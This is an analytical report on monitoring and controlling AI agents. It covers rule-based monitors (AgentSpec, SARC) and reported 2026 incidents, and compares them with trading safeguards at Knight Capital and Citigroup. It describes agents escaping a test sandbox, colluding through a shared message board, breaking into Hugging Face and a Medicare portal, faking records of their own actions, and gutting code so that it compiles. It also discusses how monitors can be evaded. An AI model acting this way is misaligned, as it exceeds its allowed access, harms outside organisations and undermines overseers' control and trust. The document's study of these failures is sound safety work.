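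The condition that each run be judged by itself causes the most trouble for companies, because they usually want a rule that no restricted information may leave the company. Suppose an agent reads a file about a pending deal and then writes to a supplier, "We would rather sign in June." If it would have written the same thing without the file, the email reveals nothing about the deal. If it chose June because the deal closes in May, the email may give something away. The steps and words are identical in both cases, so the monitor can't tell them apart without information about what the agent would have written if the file had been different.

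This is why paraphrased information is hard to control. A filter can search an email for an account number or a copied sentence, but the remark about June contains neither.

Schneider points out that a monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that rules out the leak along with other behavior. For example, it can block every external email after the agent reads restricted data. This prevents any later external email in that run from revealing restricted information, but it also blocks emails that would reveal nothing.

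### The price of a crude rule

How much of a problem that is depends on how often agents have good reason to do what the rule forbids. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a month. In 2,000 of them, the agent reads restricted data and later emails somebody outside the company, and 20 of those emails contain restricted information that the recipient shouldn't see. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible for a company whose agents email clients about the clients' accounts.

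| Rule for the 2,000 emails | Leaks stopped | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block them all | 20 | 1,980 |
| Block unless the recipient has clearance for that data | 20 | 380 |
| Scan the text, catching 90% of leaks and wrongly flagging 5% of other emails | 18 | 99 |

The crude rule blocks 99 legitimate emails for every leak it stops. Few companies would put up with that for long, and staff would probably press for exceptions until the rule stopped very little.

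The clearance rule assumes that 1,600 of the emails go to people who may see the data. It stops just as many leaks with far fewer mistakes, but someone has to keep a record of who may see what, and an error in that record can let a leak through. Scanning the text blocks the fewest legitimate emails but misses two leaks, most likely the paraphrased ones.

The company could also have a person approve all 2,000 emails. At two minutes each, that would take about 67 hours a month, and the reviewer would be looking for one leak in every hundred emails.

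### What the monitor has to recognise

Even a good rule works only if the monitor can tell what each action is. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside the system, and that whoever writes the rule has to identify them all.

An agent that can run code can also create new tools. It might write a short script that connects straight to a mail server, and a monitor that watches the email tool would detect only that the agent had run a script. Checking the script's text before it runs only partly solves this. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a language for writing rules about agents, suggests detecting file deletion by looking in the code for commands such as `os.system("rm")`, but a script could delete the same file with a different command.

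The check is safer in a place the script can't avoid. Besanson ranks four places to put a rule, from weakest to strongest: the prompt, the program that runs the agent, the tool itself, and somewhere outside the agent's process, such as a gateway that all network traffic must pass through. Kaptein and colleagues likewise say that high-risk agents should run code only in a sandbox or not at all.

Several agents together are harder to monitor than one. In the bank with an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides, the monitor must track what both agents have read. Kyvvu keeps a shared record of this, but updates take time to reach every part of the system, so the monitor may miss a violation when two agents act at almost the same moment. Nobody has settled how much of an agent's history should pass to another agent along with its answer. Besanson proposes that a delegated action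 should have only the permissions shared by every agent in the chain. That would stop one agent from using another's access, but the answer it receives could still contain information it shouldn't have.

Memory creates a similar gap within a single agent. If an agent saves restricted data to its long-term memory on Monday and emails it to someone on Tuesday, a monitor that starts every task in the clean state will allow the email. To block it, the monitor has to keep the "exposed" mark on the data from one task to the next.

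A monitor also can't detect what the user meant. Wang, Poskitt and Sun describe a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning his son, when a new employee might also be called Bob. A transfer to either is the same type of action, and the path may not show which Bob the user meant. Their rule requires the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. This is sensible for an occasional payment, but it returns the decision to the user through an approval prompt.

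All these gaps matter more if agents look for them. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan around the monitor, an assumption they call reasonable for current agents but fragile. But an agent may get around a rule without an elaborate plan. During the Bun port, agents emptied functions because that made the code compile. An agent that can't email a report might upload it to a shared folder instead, and the upload will succeed if nobody counted it as sending data outside.

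Kaptein and his co-authors also accept that fixed policies may miss drift, because each step can score below the level that triggers a response. They suggest comparing an agent's scores over many runs with a baseline, but do not yet have a criterion for how much change is too much. Drift therefore remains a problem for this approach, as Rohde argued.

Finally, if a monitor fails, the company has to choose between stopping every agent and letting them run unchecked. Kaptein and his co-authors say that only stopping them is acceptable where regulation requires the checks, so a broken monitor would halt all the work that depends on it.

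### How AgentSpec and SARC put rules into practice

AgentSpec and SARC both turn rules into checks that a program runs, but they focus on different parts of that work. AgentSpec is mainly a way to write rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. In the example about Bob, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user.

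SARC is mainly a way to decide where each rule belongs. Besanson divides rules into hard limits, which no action may break, soft limits, which an agent may exceed with a penalty, and escalation rules, which hand a decision to a person. In one of his examples, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for a manager to decide on, and refuses it if no answer comes within ten minutes.

| | AgentSpec | SARC |
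|---|---|---|
| What the author of a rule writes | Trigger, conditions, response | Source of the rule, its type, condition, place of the check, response |
| When the system can check | Before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes | Before, during and after an action |
| Possible responses | Ask the user, make the model reconsider, run a set action, stop | Block, log, slow down, escalate, abort |
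| How its creators tested it | Code, household robot and driving tasks | A simulation of purchasing |

A rule can use an agent's earlier steps to judge its next action. In one of AgentSpec's robot tasks, the agent finds a mug, fills it with water, picks it up, finds a laptop and pours the water on it. Pouring would be harmless if the agent had found a houseplant instead. AgentSpec's rule checks what the robot is about to pour onto and stops it unless the object is on a list of things that may get wet.

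The two approaches differ on whether a language model should do any of the checking. AgentSpec allows a rule to make the model reconsider its plan. Besanson advises against using another model to judge whether an action is acceptable, since it would slow each step and could give inconsistent results for the same action. Anthropic's auto mode uses a model for this purpose. Fixed conditions are more predictable, but someone has to anticipate what to check for.

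### Violations stopped, tasks lost and delay added

Wang and his co-authors tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave the coding agent 750 risky instructions, such as to post sensitive files online. The agent refused or failed to write a program for many of them, and proposed to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79 per cent. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, which leaves 275 that the system would have stopped.

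The paper claims a detection rate of over 90 per cent. It doesn't show how it calculated this, but the rate is 91 per cent after excluding two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the fault it had been asked to write. The test used only risky instructions, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same types of risk that they tested, so the test included no unforeseen types of risk.

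When a rule flagged a program, the person inspecting it made the final decision, and here the inspectors were the researchers. If ordinary users refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous programs, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, they would stop about 37 of the 275. The prompts would be different, so the true figure could be much higher. But a monitor that refers its findings to a person is only as reliable as that person, so it would be better for the rule to block clearly dangerous programs automatically.

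The robot results are the most useful because the researchers measured lost work as well as harm prevented. AgentSpec stopped the robot from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions. Without it, the robot carried out up to 79 per cent of them, depending on the type of hazard. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent, a relative drop of about 7 per cent. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous scenarios, and a single rule about pouring prevented 96 of them. In the driving tests, the car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios, but the rules came from earlier research on the same scenarios.

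Checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for code and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, a tiny delay compared with the agents' runs, which took about 25 and 10 seconds. The checking times don't include waiting for a person or a language model to respond.

Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules. Its rules flagged 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving offences. For the robot, the paper reports that the rules stopped 95.56 per cent of risky cases, but also gives a recall of 70.96 per cent. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the two figures are inconsistent.

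When the model was asked to prevent harmful spills, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering plants. Another rule made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. A person who understands the task might notice both faults by reading the rules, which takes less time than reading every action.

Checking a robot's action beforehand isn't always enough, because conditions can change while the robot is moving. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, ran 1,000 simulated trials of a system that checks robots both before and during an action. It intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, but simpler systems that checked only beforehand did equally well. When conditions changed after the robot had started, unsafe actions continued in every case without monitoring during the action, and in 22.2 per cent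 of cases with it.

Besanson's test of SARC was also a simulation. In each of 50 runs, an agent placed up to 1,000 purchase orders and earned a higher reward the more it spent, which gave it a reason to break the rules. The rules required approval for orders above €50,000, required a review of new suppliers, and limited spending in any 24-hour period. The table gives averages per run.

| Control | Large orders placed without approval | New suppliers not reviewed | Times over the spending limit | Cases sent to a person |
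|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
| Rule on order size | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| Rules on order size and suppliers | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

Two simpler controls stopped the large orders as well as SARC did. SARC did better on the spending limit because only SARC had a rule that slowed the agent's spending. Besanson acknowledges that another system with the same rule should do about as well. The simulation therefore mostly confirms that a monitor stops what its rules cover when every check works perfectly. The delay of 21 milliseconds per step that he lists for SARC is a number he put into the model.

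Besanson then made the checks imperfect. When they missed 10 per cent of violations and failed to run 5 per cent of the time, an average of 3.66 large orders per run went through without approval. A simple calculation gives a similar figure: 26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9. Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in the checks and not on how many opportunities the agent has to break a rule. But he didn't vary the number of opportunities in this test, and the calculation multiplies that number by the error rate. With the same checks, ten times as many orders would therefore let about ten times as many violations through.

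The human workload would also grow with the number of orders. SARC sent 160 cases per 1,000 orders to a person, which comes to 16 hours of work at the simulation's six minutes per case.

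## The agent incidents of 2026 and how long they took to notice

Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents won't plan around the monitor. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI came close to doing so when they escaped a test environment meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Machines enforced limits on these agents, and people investigated alerts about them before the break-in, so both kinds of control had a chance to work.

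### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but all of them could install software packages from a shared internal service. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

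Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on the shared service and used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The attacking agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

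The agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness, and many recognised that the attack was not allowed. One wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack.

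| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on the shared service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI shuts the service down and starts repairs |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
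| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely source |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company cut the agents off on 13 July, about two and a half days after they first extracted confidential data. It could have acted sooner. Several security tools had picked up signals, but nothing combined them into one urgent alert during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models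 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What OpenAI's staff already knew

Hugging Face knew nothing about the intruder it was looking for, but people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. They worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

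By 5 July, the agents' traffic had crashed the service. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board, which colleagues had found eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were online again through a different flaw.

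Faster reading would have made little difference here. On 27 June, the staff had read enough to know that agents were communicating when they should have been isolated, but no rule required them to stop the test or tell the people who would handle the next alert. Even stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because the attackers came from runs that started in July. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to suspend all such tests until it understood how agents were getting out.

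Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". But almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later, and it had no mandate to judge OpenAI's response.

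Human speed did matter on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. That is reasonable for a Sunday, but it fits the argument that human responders are too slow for agents. An automatic stop at the first alert would have come more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets. The same automatic stop would also have ended the tests on 27 June.

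### Reading 70,000 messages

At one minute per item, one person would need about 1,167 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read everything the agents posted. The agents posted about 580 items an hour over roughly five days, so ten people at a time, working in shifts, could have kept up as the posts appeared.

Noticing the attack would have taken much less reading. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the material on the board concerned Hugging Face. Someone who opened five items at random had a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one about the attack (1 − 0.4⁵). The messages were cryptic, so a reader might have needed more than five to understand what was happening. But the main obstacle was that the people who could have acted didn't know the board existed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 of them used the board.

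The volume of material was a serious problem for investigators trying to reconstruct the attack. Three investigators had six days on site, and METR received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. A transcript of two million tokens contains very roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious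 code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but it couldn't rule that out.

METR says that it couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI models, and that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors. These errors probably don't affect the headline counts much. The descriptions of why agents acted as they did are less certain, because they depend more on the judgement of the model that did the reading.

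Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. A company that relies on AI models to investigate emergencies should therefore check beforehand whether they will process such requests.

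The records may also be unreliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents faked the record of some of their own actions. OpenAI's report of the same day says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs, and METR found only small, obvious tests. But a rule that judges an agent by its earlier steps needs an accurate record of those steps.

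### Two cases that took months

An OpenAI agent collecting public data on health spending in Australia got into restricted files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

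OpenAI discovered the access in August while reviewing its models' past activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, shows the company had noted it by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. OpenAI's chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister nine days earlier, and the breach hadn't come up. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

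About eight weeks passed before OpenAI noticed, and another four before it told anyone affected. The second delay had nothing to do with reading speed, and it left a flaw in a government website unreported while somebody else could have found it. In HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia's home affairs minister says attackers usually first use a weakness about ten hours after its discovery, down from two and a half years. If he is even roughly right, four weeks was much longer than an attacker who found the flaw would have needed to use it.

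In the third case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

| Incident | First access | Developer told those affected or the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
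| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 30 July | At least 91 days |

OpenAI probably made the connection to Hugging Face quickly because Hugging Face was already investigating. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found, Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. Nobody at the Medicare portal seems to have noticed anything, so discovering that incident depended on OpenAI looking back through its records.

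These three delays may also be shorter than typical, because the table can't include incidents nobody has noticed. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst.

### Failures of containment and failures of review

Containment limits what an agent can reach, and review is how people or machines find out what it has done. All three incidents began when containment failed, for different reasons.

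| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No internet and no contact between agents | The public can't open restricted files | Tests mustn't reach outside organisations |
| Did a machine enforce it? | Internet: yes, but flaws let agents through. Contact: not on the shared service | Yes, but the portal had a flaw | Not reliably, because of the wrong settings |
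| Who or what noticed? | Hugging Face's automated detection, then an OpenAI alert | OpenAI's review of past activity | Anthropic made the breaches public |
| Would faster human reading have helped? | Hardly, because staff had already seen the signs | Only if someone had known which run to read | Less than checking the settings beforehand |

At OpenAI, the rule against internet access was clear and a machine enforced it. It failed because the agents could reach a service that was itself online. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, which left any others open. After 20 July, it cut the test environment off from the service and at first denied all outbound connections. This cruder rule doesn't require anyone to predict the next flaw, but it blocks legitimate work that needs packages or web pages.

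The rule against contact between agents was weaker, because the shared service didn't isolate its users from each other. A monitor that watched each agent separately would also have had trouble detecting a joint attack, the same gap Kaptein and colleagues found in the bank with two agents.

The Medicare case supports the argument that people can't read everything. OpenAI says its retrospective reviews covered millions of runs. At ten minutes each, a million runs would take one person about 80 years of full-time work, so software had to pick out the suspicious ones. The software could have flagged them in June if OpenAI had been running it on that agent's work. Faster human reading would have helped only after the software had selected which runs to read.

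In Anthropic's case, the right control would have been to check before the test whether it could reach the outside world. A test's settings are fixed before it starts, so a person or a program can check this once. Critics call this kind of advance decision static, but here it would not have required faster human review or smarter monitoring.

The Hugging Face breach also involved a failure that neither control covers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) as of security. OpenAI found that the research model was rewarded during training for probing its surroundings and working around limits, and that it did this more often as training went on.

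### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company also delayed the launch of a new model after the Medicare breach became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Pauses give staff time to repair the controls, but they don't make incidents easier to notice once work resumes.

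The more lasting change is wider automated monitoring. OpenAI already used software to read many of its models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but did not run it during the tests that led to the breach. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

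That estimate is probably optimistic. OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so it already knew what they needed to catch when it tested them. Chain-of-thought monitoring also works only while models write their plans down openly. The agents in July did, and METR found that they seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning. Even when staff receive an alert, they may not act on it. On 27 June, they understood much of the alert they received and carried on.

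A new rule addresses that last problem by requiring responders to pause the activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas the new rule requires a pause even when responders are unsure. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the alert of 19 July, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds.

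The rule's success depends on how often the monitors are wrong, and OpenAI doesn't give their error rate. Suppose the monitors watch 30,000 harmless runs a day and one in a thousand triggers a severe alert. Staff would get 30 false alarms a day and could spend up to 15 hours investigating them. After a few weeks, they might start dismissing alerts too readily, as people do with approval prompts.

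OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. Seven might never have organised themselves into a group, but a barrier would still have been necessary, because one agent was enough to find the exposed credentials.

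In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the July tests would have had to claim that agents couldn't get online. The discoveries of late May and 27 June had already disproved this, so a safety case would have helped only if someone had a duty to withdraw it when new evidence came in.

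The agents did most of their damage over a weekend. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised for the Medicare breach and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies had until then decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report them. In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a new regulator and compulsory reporting within a time limit it has yet to set. If that limit runs from when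 a company notices a breach, it could have removed most of the four weeks OpenAI took to send its email, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

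## Trading controls that act at machine speed

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping their agents. A stockbroker's software can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. Trading firms had this problem long before AI agents existed, and regulators responded by requiring automatic limits on the orders that software can send to the market.

### Limits that apply before an order reaches the market

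The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, including those that let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these firms to have controls that reject an order if its price or size is outside set bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate. They must also reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a credit or capital limit set beforehand:

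reject if (exposure so far + value of the new order) > limit

If a customer has a limit of $10 million and has already committed $9.5 million, the firm's system accepts an order for $400,000 and rejects one for $600,000. The decision depends on earlier orders, but the computer needs only a running total to apply the limit. A rule that blocks outside email after an agent has read restricted data similarly depends on earlier actions.

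The rule sets no numerical limits. Each firm chooses limits appropriate to its business, and machines apply them to orders. The firm must keep the financial limits under its own exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them. People at the firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

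That code, called Power Peg, was part of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked, and left Power Peg on its servers. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its on-off switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to be checked.

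On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. It lost more than $460 million.

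Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but Knight's staff had nearly an hour and a half of warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that named the program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails came about once a minute, slowly enough to read, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't look at them.

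Once trading began, only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small. The unwanted trades were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Someone had to watch it and remember the limits, because it sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. Senior staff saw a large position growing but couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

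Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second ($6.65 billion over 2,700 seconds). At that pace, a $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have taken effect in about one second.

The SEC also found that Knight's software didn't compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and that its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It says a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the whole event. That check would have been ordinary human review, with a second person looking at one change to eight servers.

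Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for more than a year by then. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that fault but didn't look for similar ones. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

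### Citigroup's order for $444 billion

The Citigroup case allows a closer comparison, because a trader there faced automatic blocks and dismissible warnings in the same minute. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the value, which created instructions to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

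The trader checked one field that normally shows the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price of each unit and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

Citigroup's system had two kinds of limit. A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. That morning, the system listed both together in a single pop-up of 711 messages, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which also supervises the firm, counts 65 hard blocks among the 711. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list.

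| Control | Could the trader dismiss it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares per company | No | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Warning at $50 million, or 30% of a day's usual trading, per company | Yes | The trader dismissed it |
| Warning at $100 million for the whole basket | Yes | It showed no amount because data was missing, and the trader dismissed it |
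| Final confirmation showing about $196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | No | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Automatic suspension during trading | No | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value before it left the trader's system, and the warnings stopped none of it. The remainder was still over 3,000 times what the trader had intended to sell. Poor design partly explains why the warnings failed, since few people would read 40 screens of messages. But the trader also approved the final confirmation, a short box that showed the figure of $196 billion. People who approve an AI agent's commands all day make similar mistakes.

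One event can't show how often warnings work. When a trader reads a warning and corrects the order, no regulator publishes a notice about it. The hard blocks also had much higher thresholds than the warnings, so they dealt with the most obvious errors.

The FCA and the PRA concluded that the hard blocks were too weak. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, which was below the $2 billion limit but far above the average of about $170,000 in the intended basket. London also had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. By 2022 it was set at $4 billion and would have cancelled the entire basket.

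Citigroup introduced the $4 billion block in London 11 days later and cut the limit per company to $250 million. If a trader accidentally entered ten times the intended amount, or $580 million, the order would probably still get past both and trigger only warnings. A hard block has to allow the largest legitimate trade, so it catches enormous mistakes much better than moderate ones.

Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 per cent while the orders were trading. The trading program was spreading the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice and cancel the remaining orders about 14 minutes after trading began. By then the program had sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion it had received, so the damage could have been far worse.

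The staff monitoring trading didn't catch the mistake. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software hid 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The case also shows how fixed limits go out of date. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more of the orders. This fits Rohde's complaint about fixed rules, but the remedy here was for someone to review the limit.

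A limit is also weak if the people it restricts can change it, because it then works only as a warning. According to the PRA, traders changed a maximum order value in a different Citigroup system 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required.

### Stopping the whole market

A firm's own limits can't stop a panic in which thousands of firms sell at once. US exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers for such panics since 1988, the year after the crash of October 1987. If the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A computer compares the index with these thresholds every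 second.

The circuit breakers halted trading only once before 2020, in October 1997, and then four times within ten days in March 2020. On 16 March, the index crossed the 7 per cent threshold one second after the market opened.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) concludes that the circuit breaker "worked as intended". More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly each time it was triggered. According to the report, the futures exchange CME wasn't connected to the automatic signal, so its staff halted trading by hand when they heard about each breach on a conference call. This took about a minute, and in the meantime people traded roughly 4,400 contracts.

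It is less certain whether the halts helped. The working group found that prices became steadier after trading resumed, but its members were the industry regulator and the exchanges that run the breakers, with trading firms as advisers. Prices might also have settled without a halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) argues that breakers can make a fall worse. Investors who expect a halt know that they won't be able to sell during it, so some sell early. This pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen and his co-authors compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. They then examined S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020 and found that, as their model predicted, prices swung more and further falls became more likely as the market approached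 the threshold.

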